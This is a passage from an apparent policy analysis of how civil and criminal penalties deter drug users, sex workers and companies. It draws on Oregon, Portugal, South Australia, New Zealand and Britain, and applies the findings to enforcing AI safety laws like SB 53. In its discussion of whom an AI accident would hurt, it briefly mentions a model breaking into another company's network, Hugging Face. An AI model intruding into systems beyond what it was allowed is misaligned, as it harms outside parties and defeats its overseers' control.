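The unpaid tickets helped discredit Measure 110, along with rising overdose deaths, public drug use and slow spending on treatment. In 2024 the legislature passed House Bill 4002, which made possession a misdemeanor again from 1 September. The law also encourages police to send people to "deflection", a local programme that offers treatment or other services instead of prosecution.

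Police made 9,893 arrests involving possession in almost a year after the change, Jefferson Public Radio reports, but only 2,595 were for possession alone. In the rest, people were also accused of another crime, such as theft or trespassing. In the last year of Measure 110, courts received about 4,090 ticket cases, very few of which included a crime. Some people now go to deflection without an arrest, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. But there is no sign that the criminal penalty led police across the state to stop many more people for possession alone. The main change may be that police now add a possession charge when they arrest someone for something else.

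Washington County is an exception. Its police wrote 102 tickets in 43 months, then made 117 arrests for possession alone in less than eight months after the law changed, or about six times as many per month, according to figures from the Oregon Legislature (2025). Police there seem to have thought a $100 ticket wasn't worth writing, so the milder penalty made punishment less certain as well as less severe.

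Deflection has reached more people than the hotline did, but most of those with a recorded outcome did not finish it. Keck (2026), in *Oregon Behavioral Health Deflection Program*, counts 2,860 referrals across 26 county programmes by November 2025. Jefferson Public Radio reports that about 48% of the 1,308 people who had entered a programme did not complete it. Beck and Ash-Houchen (2025), in *Oregon Behavioral Health Deflection Program*, give a failure rate of 69% among 907 cases with a recorded outcome. Both percentages represent about 630 people, but the first is lower because its total includes people who were still in a programme and might yet fail.

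The way police make a referral may matter. When an officer handed someone over to a deflection worker in person, 82% enrolled, compared with 72% of those who only received instructions to report. The first group was also more likely to finish (32% compared with 22%). Officers may have chosen more willing people for the personal handover, so it may not have caused the whole difference. People who only received instructions faced a criminal charge if they didn't enroll, and even they enrolled at a far higher rate than people with tickets had called the hotline.

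Willamette Week's *After Anemic Early Results, Multnomah County Updated Its Program* (2026) reports that the county's district attorney began charging people who failed deflection only in January 2026. By the summer his office had reviewed nine failed cases and brought charges in seven. Multnomah County says the share of people completing the programme has risen from 24% to 43%, but the newer figure represents only nine people.

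Few people in the county get that far. Police made 1,570 possession arrests there between September 2024 and early June 2026, or two or three a day, and only 78 people entered deflection in the first three months of 2026. Portland's deputy police chief said he could fill a bus with 200 drug users straight away if his officers had time. Brandon del Pozo, a former police officer who studies these programmes, is sceptical. He points out that police used to complain decriminalization kept them from acting, and now say they don't act when they see drugs. Both could be true, since a shortage of officers limits enforcement whatever the penalty is. Restoring the criminal penalty did not make punishment likely for most drug users in Portland.

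### Portugal's commissions and police diversion

Portugal avoids some of these problems because police send people to a meeting instead of giving them a bill. Someone found with a small amount of a drug must go before one of 18 local "dissuasion commissions". The process runs in four steps:

1. Police refer the person to the local commission without making a criminal charge.
2. The commission assesses the person's drug use and needs, including whether they are dependent.
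3. It decides whether a sanction is necessary. For someone with no earlier case, the law tells the commission to suspend proceedings, on condition that the person accepts treatment if they are dependent.
4. If it does impose a sanction, it can choose community service, a ban from certain places or from seeing certain people, or a fine for someone who is not dependent. It also helps the person to contact health and social services.

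In Oregon, a person found with heroin received a written notice with a deadline, much like a driver who had parked illegally. The Portuguese commission can treat an occasional cannabis user differently from someone addicted to heroin, which a flat fine can't do. But each case takes up the time of several professionals, so the system is harder to expand than one that only issues notices.

*Diverting people who use drugs from the criminal justice system* (Blais et al., 2022) reviews 27 studies of programmes in which police divert drug users from prosecution. Some of these programmes operate where possession is still a crime. In several American cities, for example, an officer can arrest someone and then offer them a case manager, who helps with housing, food or treatment. People can stay in the programme even if they keep using drugs.

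The review by Blais and colleagues concludes that police diversion generally reduces offending and may improve health and save money. The evidence was too limited to show whether it changes drug use. The review based its conclusions partly on how many studies supported each one, regardless of the studies' size. People who accept help may also have been the most likely to stop offending anyway.

The review found that such programmes work better when police support them, the rules on who qualifies are clear and services are available quickly. Oregon had trouble with all three. Officers disliked the tickets, treatment money arrived late, and Multnomah County still excludes many people from deflection because they face a second charge such as trespassing.

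### When a milder penalty is the stronger threat

Single and colleagues describe an argument that lighter penalties could deter more because police are less reluctant to use them. In Becker's terms, this requires the chance of punishment to rise by a larger factor than the penalty falls. The South Australian figures allow a rough test. If a cannabis user would pay A$1,000 to avoid a conviction (an assumed figure) and a notice costs A$70, the chance of punishment would have to rise more than 14-fold for notices to deter more.

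| | Cases a year | Total penalty on all users |
|---|---|---|
| Old law, every case ending in a conviction | 7,500 | A$7.5 million |
| Notices, if everyone paid | 16,321 | A$1.1 million |
| Notices, with 46% ending in a conviction | 16,321 | A$8.1 million |

If everyone had paid their fines, more than twice as many people would have been punished, but the total threat would still have fallen by about 85%. It stayed close to its old level only because so many unpaid notices led to convictions. The scheme is therefore weak evidence that fines alone can replace a criminal penalty, even when police use them far more often. The threat was also small for any one person. In a telephone survey about ten years after the scheme began, 39% of South Australians said they had used cannabis and only 3.3% had ever received a notice.

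Oregon had neither a high chance of punishment nor a serious penalty for ignoring the fine. A ticket cost people less than $8 on average, and in some counties almost nobody got one.

### One attorney general and a few developers

AI developers are unlikely to leave fines unpaid the way people did in Oregon, because they have bank accounts, known addresses and investors who would notice an unpaid court judgment. Under laws like SB 53, the greater risk is that nobody brings a case, much as police in Washington County wrote hardly any tickets.

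Net widening is unlikely in California because the conditions that produced it in South Australia are missing. Police in South Australia came across cannabis while doing other work and could deal with it on the spot. California's attorney general has to sue a company that can afford to fight for years, and can win at most $1 million per violation. A South Australian notice brought in more than it cost, but a contested case over one late document might not. Like Portland's police, the attorney general's staff also have other urgent work.

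Relying on one official to enforce a law adds another risk. When police in one Oregon county ignored the fine, police in others still used it, but if California's attorney general decides not to enforce SB 53, nobody else can. However, New York and Illinois will soon have their own laws to enforce.

The small number of companies also raises each one's chance of being sued. If a law covered five developers and the attorney general sued one each year, each would face a 20% chance of being sued in a given year, far higher than a cannabis user's chance of getting a notice. Cases against famous companies also attract publicity, which elected officials usually want. Several attorneys general opened investigations of OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face break-in. The most likely outcome is therefore a few prominent cases after serious incidents, with little enforcement of routine duties.

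New York's daily fine for operating without a current disclosure statement could work more like a South Australian notice, because it doesn't require a lawsuit. Legislatures could set similar fines for breaching other duties that are easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework or filing a report by a deadline. They could also copy South Australia's automatic steps, so that a company that ignored a reminder would owe a larger fine without anyone deciding whether to pursue the case. Automatic fines would not work for judgments about whether a model is safe, because a company would have good reason to contest those judgments.

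## Stigma for people and for companies

To find out what harm a criminal record does, Lenton, Humeniuk and colleagues (2000), in *Infringement Versus Conviction*, interviewed 136 people whom police had caught with cannabis. Half were South Australians who had paid a cannabis notice and so avoided a conviction. The other half were Western Australians with a conviction for a minor cannabis offence in the previous ten years.

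| Problem that people blamed on getting caught | Paid a notice | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2% | 32% |
| Further trouble with the law | 0% | 32% |
| Relationships | 5% | 20% |
| Housing | 0% | 16% |

About 22 of the 68 convicted people reported trouble at work, compared with one or two of those who had paid a fine. Some of that gap may predate the penalties. The convicted group, in Western Australia, had more often faced a search warrant than the fined group, in South Australia, so some of them may already have been known to police. Someone with a conviction may also blame it for a job they would have lost anyway. Everyone in the South Australian group had paid, but nearly half of all notices in that state ended in a conviction. The study therefore shows the benefit of a paid fine, which is larger than the benefit of the scheme as a whole.

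The great majority of people used cannabis again after either penalty. The stigma of a conviction did considerable harm to those convicted but hardly changed their behaviour. It may still have deterred others who feared for their jobs, but Lenton and colleagues could not test this because they interviewed only people who had been caught.

### What employers do with a record

Schwartz and Skolnick (1962), in *Two Studies of Legal Stigma*, found that a criminal record substantially harmed the job prospects of unskilled workers, while malpractice suits did no widespread harm to doctors' careers. This suggests that a criminal label does more damage than a civil one, but the difference could be due as much to publicity or the standing of the medical profession. Every employer in the study knew about the worker's record, while few patients knew their doctor had been sued. The doctors were also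 describing their own careers and may have played down the damage.

Later experiments removed most of these differences by sending matched applicants to real employers. In Milwaukee in 2001, a pair of young white men and a pair of young black men applied for 350 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported a felony drug conviction and 18 months in prison, while the other reported no record and the same amount of work experience. Employers called back the white applicant 34% of the time when he had no record and 17% when he had one. They called back the black applicant without a record 14% of the time, no more often than the white applicant with one, and a record cut the black applicant's chances by nearly two-thirds.

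A criminal record reduced callbacks much more when the employer had asked about convictions. About a quarter of the application forms had no question about them, and on those the applicants revealed the record in other ways, for example by listing a parole officer as a reference. Employers who had asked called back 35% of applicants without a record and 12% of those with one. Among employers who hadn't asked, the figures were 33% and 25%.

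A minor arrest that never led to a conviction does much less harm. In Minnesota in 2007 and 2008, pairs of young men applied for 300 entry-level jobs, and one of each pair reported such an arrest, for disorderly conduct. The men who reported the arrest were about four percentage points less likely to get a callback. Some employers said in interviews that they presumed people innocent until convicted.

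Employers therefore seem to distinguish between an accusation and a conviction. But the Milwaukee applicant had also been to prison for a serious crime, which may have mattered more than the conviction itself. Neither experiment included an applicant with a civil fine. The closest evidence is the Australian interviews, which suggest that a paid fine carries very little stigma.

### New Zealand after 2003

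If the law creates stigma, removing a penalty should reduce it. New Zealand removed its penalties around sex work in 2003. One measure of stigma before and after the change is the share of sex workers who hid their work from their doctor. *Sex workers' utilisation of health services in a decriminalised environment* (Abel, 2014) reports that 52% did so in 1999 and 46% in 2006/07.

A fall of six percentage points is small, and the two surveys covered different people. The first covered 302 women in Christchurch, and the second covered 772 people in five cities, including men and transgender workers. In the second survey, street workers were much more likely to tell their doctor about their work than brothel workers were (69% compared with 50%), so the mix of respondents could account for some or all of the fall. Not telling a doctor about sex work is also an imperfect sign of stigma. One woman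 in Abel's interviews saw no need to mention it, and another had a doctor who also treated her mother, brother and daughters.

Three years may have been too short for the stigma to fade. Armstrong interviewed 26 sex workers for *Two decades after decriminalisation, NZ's sex workers still need protection from discrimination* (2024), and they believed that the stigma was slowly fading. They described few cases of discrimination but still feared it, for instance from a landlord who found out about their job. New Zealand law gives them little recourse if that happens. When the Australian states of Victoria and Queensland later removed their penalties, they also banned such discrimination.

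Nobody has measured how much public attitudes toward sex work in New Zealand have changed, but the stigma clearly lasted many years after the penalties ended. Expressive theories of law would have predicted a faster change. If breaking an AI safety rule became a crime, people might be just as slow to start disapproving of it.

### How to measure a company's lost reputation

Rasmusen (1995) treats stigma as a response to information, because employers and lenders learn something about a person from a conviction. The same reasoning applies to companies, and economists can use share prices to estimate the damage to the many companies that are publicly traded.

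They use a method called an event study, which compares what a share did when bad news came out with what it would normally have done:

1. Using about a year of earlier prices, researchers estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market. This gives two numbers: *α*, the shares' average daily return when the market stays flat, and *β*, how strongly they follow the market.
2. For the days around the announcement, they calculate the "abnormal return", which is the actual return minus (*α* + *β* × the market's return).
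3. They multiply the abnormal return by the company's market value to get the loss in money.
4. They subtract the fine, any compensation and other expected legal costs. The remainder is the estimated loss of reputation.

Suppose a company is worth £10 billion and its shares normally match the market's return. On the day a regulator announces a £20 million fine, the market rises by 0.5% and the shares fall by 1.5%. The abnormal return is −2%, a loss of £200 million. Researchers would subtract the fine and put the reputational loss at £180 million.

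The last step is the weakest, because the remainder includes everything else investors learned that day. For example, a company that has to stop a profitable illegal practice loses that income even if every customer forgives the company. American cases are also difficult because news of an investigation, a charge, a settlement and a private lawsuit can come out over several years, and researchers have to add up the price changes.

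### Who was harmed matters more than how much

The largest reputational losses come from accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, which would break down as follows:

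- about $93 million because the false accounts had inflated the share price in the first place
- about $33 million for expected fines and lawsuits
- about $253 million for lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now demand better terms

So the market's penalty was more than seven times the legal penalty. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because investors also learn from news of fraud that the managers are bad at their jobs, which would lower the share price even if nobody stopped doing business with the company. The cases also mix civil and criminal proceedings, so the estimate doesn't separate the effect of a criminal label from the effect of being exposed.

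Pollution looks very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of them with a documented fine, according to the investment firm Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, got the same result, and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either.

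A likely explanation is that people who lose money to a dishonest company can stop dealing with it, while people who live downstream of a polluting factory were never its customers. The factory's customers have no reason to think its products have got worse.

Britain offered a way to test this explanation under a single set of regulators. Until about 2011, British financial regulators normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Investors hardly ever sued afterwards. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 enforcement cases and kept the 40 that involved a listed company, had not leaked, and were announced on a day when nothing else happened to the company.

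| Who was harmed | Examples | Cases | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | Mis-selling, misleading advertisements, late announcements to shareholders | 26 | −2.62% |
| Outsiders | Weak checks on money laundering, market misconduct, failure to report trades | 14 | +0.24% |

The small rise in the second group is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 14 cases, the margin of error is more than two percentage points either way, so these companies may have suffered a moderate loss that the study could not detect. Investors may also have seen some of the offences, such as failing to report trades, as minor paperwork failures. The pollution studies are better evidence because they cover many more cases and more obvious harm. Since both sets of evidence agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that investors mark down a company's shares for harming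 the people it deals with, but hardly at all for harming anyone else.

Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine. They also found that the loss did not depend on the size of the fine, which for the median company was 0.01% of its market value. If so, the ratio changes with the size of the fine. For example, a £90 million reputational loss is nine times a £10 million fine but less than twice a £50 million one. City A.M.'s *Credible deterrence* cautions that the ratio may no longer hold because British fines have grown so much. The more useful finding for AI laws is that a small fine can trigger a large loss, provided the violation gives customers or investors a reason to worry.

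### Whom an AI accident would hurt

A chatbot that leaks its users' files harms the developer's own customers, and the evidence suggests that the market would punish the company. But the July break-in harmed another company, Hugging Face, and the catastrophes that SB 53 and similar laws address would mostly kill or injure people who had no dealings with the developer. Reputation therefore seems likely to give the least protection against the harms that worry legislators most.

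In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that penalties for harming outsiders should be much larger than penalties for harming customers or investors, because the law has to provide the deterrence that the market doesn't. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million looks too low by that standard.

The comparison with pollution may be too pessimistic. Drivers learn nothing about the quality of petrol from an oil spill, but when a model breaks into a stranger's network, the developer's customers are often running the same model or a close relative on their own networks, and could reasonably wonder whether they are next. A false statement about safety testing also resembles accounting fraud more than pollution, because investors and business customers may have relied on it. Of SB 53's four failures, lying would probably lose a developer the most business.

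For stigma to hurt a company, its customers also need other suppliers to choose from. Rasmusen argues that the strength of stigma depends partly on how common crime is. If one supplier in 20 has a conviction, buyers can easily avoid that supplier, but if half of them do, a conviction does little to help buyers choose. Once most of the few frontier developers have paid a fine, a buyer learns little from another fine against one of them.

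### What publicity adds to a fine

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers with large civil penalties. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming* explains that the publicity was meant to act as a further penalty and give employers another reason to comply.

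Under the policy, OSHA issued a press release only if the penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. An employer fined $41,000 has probably done nothing much worse than one fined $39,000, but in a region with the lower cutoff only the first would appear in the newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine when studying what other workplaces did next.

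After an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reports that the effect weakened with distance but extended up to 31 miles, and that fewer workers were injured. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections for the same improvement. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers told him their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

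That fear was reasonable. One week after OSHA publicized violations at a company that made flavourings, Starbucks stopped buying from it.

According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), press releases improved workplaces only in areas where unions were strong. This is probably because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and a union helps them press the demand. The finding fits the share-price evidence, because workers deal with the company and can make trouble for it.

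Journalists already follow frontier AI developers closely, so an official announcement of a fine would add less than it would for a flavouring factory whose violations would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It could still add a finding that the company broke the law, which journalists can't make. Business customers and the company's own engineers, who can easily find work elsewhere, would be best placed to act on that finding.

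Publicity is much harder to use when incident reports are confidential, as they can be in California and would be under the FRONTIER Act. There is a good argument for confidentiality, since a company that expects headlines after every honest report will want to report less. A state could keep the reports confidential and publicize only the penalties, including those for failing to report.

### Losing the government as a customer

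A company can also lose access to public contracts if it is convicted. American agencies can "debar" a company, or exclude it from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Even without a conviction, a civil judgment for fraud or good evidence of serious misconduct can be enough. But a conviction saves the agency from proving the facts again. An indictment alone can justify suspending the company until the case is over. In the European Union, public buyers must exclude companies with convictions for certain crimes, such as corruption and fraud.

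Officially, debarment protects the government from dishonest suppliers and is not a punishment. But it can cost a company with large public contracts far more than the fine. It also partly makes up for the gap shown by the share-price evidence, because it makes at least one large customer respond to harm done to outsiders. In November 2012 the oil company BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers. Within two weeks the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts, and the suspension lasted until March 2014.

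AI developers also sell to governments, so debarment is a real threat to them. The threat is less credible when the government can't do without the supplier, because agency heads can make exceptions for compelling reasons. They would find it harder to replace one of the few companies that train the best models than a company that sells office furniture.

### Arthur Andersen

The best-known warning about stigma is the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of false accounts. As regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. Federal prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Federal rules bar firms with a felony conviction from auditing public companies,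 and Andersen had stopped doing so by the end of August.

The judge fined Andersen $500,000. The firm had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, very few of whom had ever worked on Enron. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

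The charge was not the only cause of Andersen's collapse. Clients had begun leaving as soon as the Enron scandal broke, and Andersen had been involved in other accounting scandals before it. An auditor is also unusually vulnerable to stigma, because investors rely on its signature only if they trust it. BP, as an oil company, depends less on such trust, and it survived a guilty plea over 11 deaths.

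Even so, the case bears out Khanna's objection that judges can't control how much a conviction damages a company's reputation. Many of Andersen's clients left before the trial started, and overturning the conviction did not bring them back. A conviction would probably hurt an AI developer less than an auditor but more than an oil company. The developer's customers can test a model for themselves, but they have to trust the developer about dangers that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

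### Less stigma for drug users, more for companies

Drug reformers prefer a fine to a conviction because it carries less stigma, whereas regulators of companies want a civil penalty to carry stigma. British financial regulators regard publicity as a legitimate part of enforcement, and OSHA made a deliberate effort to create stigma that its fines had not produced.

The two positions can be reconciled. Stigma is useful when it warns people who might otherwise get hurt, and when the offender can shed it by behaving better. Starbucks had good reason to ask how its supplier treated workers. An employer learns very little from an old cannabis conviction about how someone will do the job, and turning that person away may make reoffending more likely, since steady work is one of the strongest predictors that a person will stop offending. A sex worker who hides her job from her doctor because of stigma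 may miss tests she needs.

Companies can also suffer from stigma that lasts too long. If customers and public buyers kept avoiding a developer after it had replaced its managers and fixed its testing, the developer would gain little by reforming. Excluding a company from contracts for a fixed period, with a way to end the exclusion early, gives it a better reason to change than permanent stigma would.

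### Who would carry the stigma of a criminal charge

A charge against the company first hurts its shareholders, by lowering the share price, and then anyone whose job depends on its customers. At an AI developer these groups often overlap, because many engineers own shares. Skilled engineers would find new jobs more easily than most of Andersen's staff did, but some could see their shares lose much of their value because of a decision they had opposed.

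It is less clear how much stigma would reach the executives. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible for false accounts in 788 enforcement actions that began in 1978 or later. Other researchers take the results as evidence that those people suffered significant consequences. Much of that evidence predates a change in American practice after 2003, when prosecutors increasingly settled with companies without pursuing the executives. The findings conflict for board members, who supervise the executives. The fraud study by Karpoff and colleagues cites two papers that found little damage to directors' reputations after investors sued their companies for fraud, and a third that found they lost seats on other boards.

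The experiments with job applicants are a poor guide here because they involved young men looking for entry-level work. An executive with rare skills and rich friends may be more like the doctors in 1962, whose careers mostly survived the lawsuits. But those suits were civil and few patients had heard of them, while the prosecution of a senior figure at an AI company would be widely known in the industry. Some people there might admire an executive who had defied the government to release a model, especially if no harm followed, but they would find it harder to admire one who had lied about a danger to the public.

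The stigma of a charge against a company falls on whoever still works there, even if the people responsible have left, whereas a personal charge would follow them to their next jobs. The FRONTIER Act's prison term would therefore put most of the stigma on the people who chose to defy an emergency order. Once the company had dismissed them, customers could keep buying from it and the engineers who had objected could keep their jobs.

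## How companies respond to civil and criminal penalties

AI developers resemble paper mills, factories and water companies more than they resemble drug users or sex workers, because they have lawyers and known addresses. Researchers have studied for decades how such companies respond to enforcement, but have very rarely separated the effects of civil penalties from those of criminal ones.

### Many studies, few clear effects

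Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, looked for every English-language study published before 2012 that tested whether legal measures reduce offending by companies or their managers. They found 265, but many reported too little data to use. The table gives some of their averages for companies. A positive correlation means more enforcement went with less offending.

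| What the studies measured | Studies | Average correlation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures combined | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined measures had a statistically significant effect, and a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. Five studies of new or stricter laws found a very small benefit that could be due to chance. The results for inspections conflict. Eight other studies, which compared groups of companies instead of calculating correlations, found a large reduction in offending. One likely reason is that regulators send inspectors to the worst companies, so heavily inspected companies can have high rates of offending even if inspections reduce it.

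*What Works?*, a follow-up by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), used 80 results from 58 studies and found much the same. Inspections and similar policies were the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though they did not do so in every type of study. Combined measures reduced it consistently, and Schell-Busey and colleagues concluded that a mixture would probably work best.

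That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The "combined" studies merged data on several tools into one measure, for example by adding together people's answers about the chances of prosecution and of inspection. They were not trials in which a regulator used several tools at once. A merged measure may show a clearer effect simply because it captures a regulator's overall strictness better than a measure of any single tool does.

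The largest review of corporate deterrence can't show whether prison adds to the deterrent effect of fines, because its punishment category groups guilty verdicts and jail sentences with fines.

CrimeSolutions' *Corporate crime deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, uses the 2014 review to label these strategies "Ineffective". This rating is too harsh, because the ten punishment studies are consistent with either no effect or a moderate one, and the rating leaves out both the combined measures and the eight favourable studies of inspections. Some of the reviewers later warned, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), that pooling studies is problematic in a field that defines its subject so loosely. In the review, for example, "corporate crime" covers anything from forgetting to file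 a report to the fraud at Enron.

Simpson and colleagues also found that studies with weaker designs tended to show stronger deterrence. A few well-designed studies are therefore more useful than averages across all the studies.

### What one fine did to other mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American mills that made pulp, paper or cardboard, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report monthly how much of two common pollutants it released into the water. Slightly more than 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month, and 99 of the 217 did so at least once.

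One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds over the following year, for example from 20 to about 7 in every 1,000 monthly reports. Nearly all of this reduction came from mills changing their beliefs about the regulator. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had, presumably because they now expected the regulator to fine them too. The effect on beliefs fell to less than half its original size in the second year.

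Imposing a fine mattered far more than its size. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by a further 0.11%, which implies that doubling the fine would reduce them by only about 7%. This fits the research on ordinary crime, although *Certainty of Punishment*, a later study of environmental enforcement, notes that Shimshack and Ward did not formally compare certainty with severity. If AI developers behave like the mills, the first fine under SB 53 will matter more than the statutory maximum, at least for duties that are cheap to obey.

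Regulators chose when to fine mills, so a state that starts fining them may also be getting stricter in other ways. Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections and for formal orders that carried no fine, and found that the orders had no detectable effect.

A bigger worry is that the mills reported their own pollution, so a fine might have led them to lie. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this: after a fine, mills reported about as many violations with an inspector present as without one. One reason may be that employees can go to prison for falsifying a report, while the company pays the fine for pollution. The study is therefore strong evidence that civil fines can deter companies, but it doesn't show that they would do so without criminal penalties for false reporting.

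A company's size may affect which kinds of enforcement it responds to. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (2005), Gray and Shadbegian found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. An AI developer with a big legal department may likewise respond little to an inspection unless a penalty could follow.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

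Unlike pollution research, workplace safety research has random assignment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspections clearly helped, though the margin of error for the fall in injuries runs from about 2% to 18%.

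Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a much larger federal study, which covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces. Those selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces, and they visited about a quarter of the unselected ones within three years. This made the two groups more alike, so the 3% difference may understate the effect of inspections.

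*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, reducing them by 9%. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each injury prevented. Sending inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many.

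None of this evidence shows whether inspections work because employers fear penalties or because inspectors point out hazards. An inspector who can fine an employer for a missing machine guard also shows the employer that the guard is missing. The criminal penalties behind American safety inspections are weak. An employer convicted of a wilful violation that killed a worker faces at most six months in prison, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Illinois's compulsory audits are the closest equivalent to these inspections in AI law. They too could prevent harm by finding mistakes, even if the state never fined anyone.

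### Why direct comparisons are so rare

An ideal study would take companies that had broken the same rule, fine some, prosecute the others, and compare how each group, and the companies watching it, behaved afterwards. Hardly any research comes close. Prosecutors choose the worst cases, so prosecuted companies might reoffend more often even if prosecution deters better than fines. In American securities law, the same fraud often leads to both a civil and a criminal case, which makes the effects of the two penalties hard to separate.

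Price-fixing allows a rough comparison between the United States and the European Union. In the United States it is a crime, and since 2004 individuals have faced up to ten years in prison. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their turnover but cannot penalize individuals. American prosecutors have described international cartels that fixed prices elsewhere but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison. If they are right, the threat of prison deterred people whom large fines did not. But these prosecutors have an interest in the policy, and cartels in the United States also face private lawsuits for three times the damage they cause, which may have deterred them too.

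### Britain's move away from prosecution

British regulators used to rely almost entirely on criminal law. *Regulatory Justice* (Macrory, 2006) reviewed the penalties available to 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities, and recommended using prosecution less, partly because it was too lenient.

The average fine in a case brought by the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, was £5,007. A small waste company that saved £250,000 by operating without a licence for two years was fined £25,000. Under Becker's formula, that fine would not have deterred the company even if punishment had been certain.

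Prosecution was also so slow and expensive that regulators left many violations unpunished, which Macrory called a "compliance deficit". In some industries a conviction had lost its stigma, and companies treated prosecution as part of the business cycle. He thought this might be because the courts dealt with honest mistakes and deliberate violations in much the same way. Convictions for breaking AI safety rules could lose their stigma too if every late filing were a crime.

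A court fined the gas company Transco £15 million after an explosion killed a family of four. The fine was only 5% of its after-tax profits, but Transco started replacing its pipes faster. The deaths and the publicity may have influenced that decision as much as the fine did.

Macrory wanted regulators to impose fines themselves, with no upper limit in complex cases, and to take away whatever a company had gained from its violation. Companies could appeal to a tribunal, and prosecution would remain for serious offences. The UK's *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008* adopted much of this, and a minister told the House of Commons that it implemented Macrory's key recommendations (Hansard's *Environment Protection*, 2008). The violations remained criminal offences, so the reform was closer to depenalization than to decriminalization.

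*A Perilous Gap* (2024), by Good Jobs First, an American group that tracks corporate misconduct, criticises the Act as part of a turn towards "light-touch" regulation, since it also required regulators to reduce the burden on business. Macrory's own proposals were less lenient towards companies that profited from breaking the law. The Act could make punishment heavier or lighter, depending on how regulators used it.

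Regulators barely used the Act in its first few years. By March 2012, the government had set up only one scheme under it, for environmental offences, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012). When the Environment Agency first used its new powers, it accepted £21,000 from the engineering company Invensys over packaging waste, Local Government Lawyer reported. The money went to environmental groups, not the state. Invensys also agreed to improve its procedures and pay for the investigation.

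In an enforcement undertaking, a company offers to put things right, usually with a payment, and the regulator accepts the offer instead of prosecuting. The Environment Agency publishes a list of these deals, including a £20,000 contribution from the waste company Ellgia to the National Trust, a conservation charity. *Report into Enforcement Undertakings* (2024), from WildFish, a group that campaigns for cleaner rivers, calls for more openness about the deals and for the agency to use them only where appropriate. A payment to a well-liked charity may carry less stigma than a fine of the same size.

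### What the evaluations found

The 2008 Act requires a review of each new power after three years. The Welsh Government's *Review of the use and effectiveness of civil sanctions* found that the regulator in Wales had accepted four undertakings, all over packaging waste, and had used none of its other new powers. The government consulted 31 organizations and received nine replies, most of them positive. The review reports broad agreement that the sanctions had deterred violations, but four cases are too few to establish that.

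Local authorities in Wales could also fine shops that failed to charge for plastic bags. None of the authorities that replied had fined a shop, and several found the procedure too bureaucratic for such a minor offence. One respondent thought the charge had achieved its aims without enforcement. That is believable for a rule that customers can check at the till, but much less so for one that only a company's engineers can check.

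The British reform also gave up one of the main advantages of a civil penalty, its lower standard of proof. FTB Chambers' *Reforming the Water Industry*, by barristers, explains that under the 2008 Act regulators had to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt before imposing a fixed penalty. A regulator with enough evidence to do that might as well prosecute.

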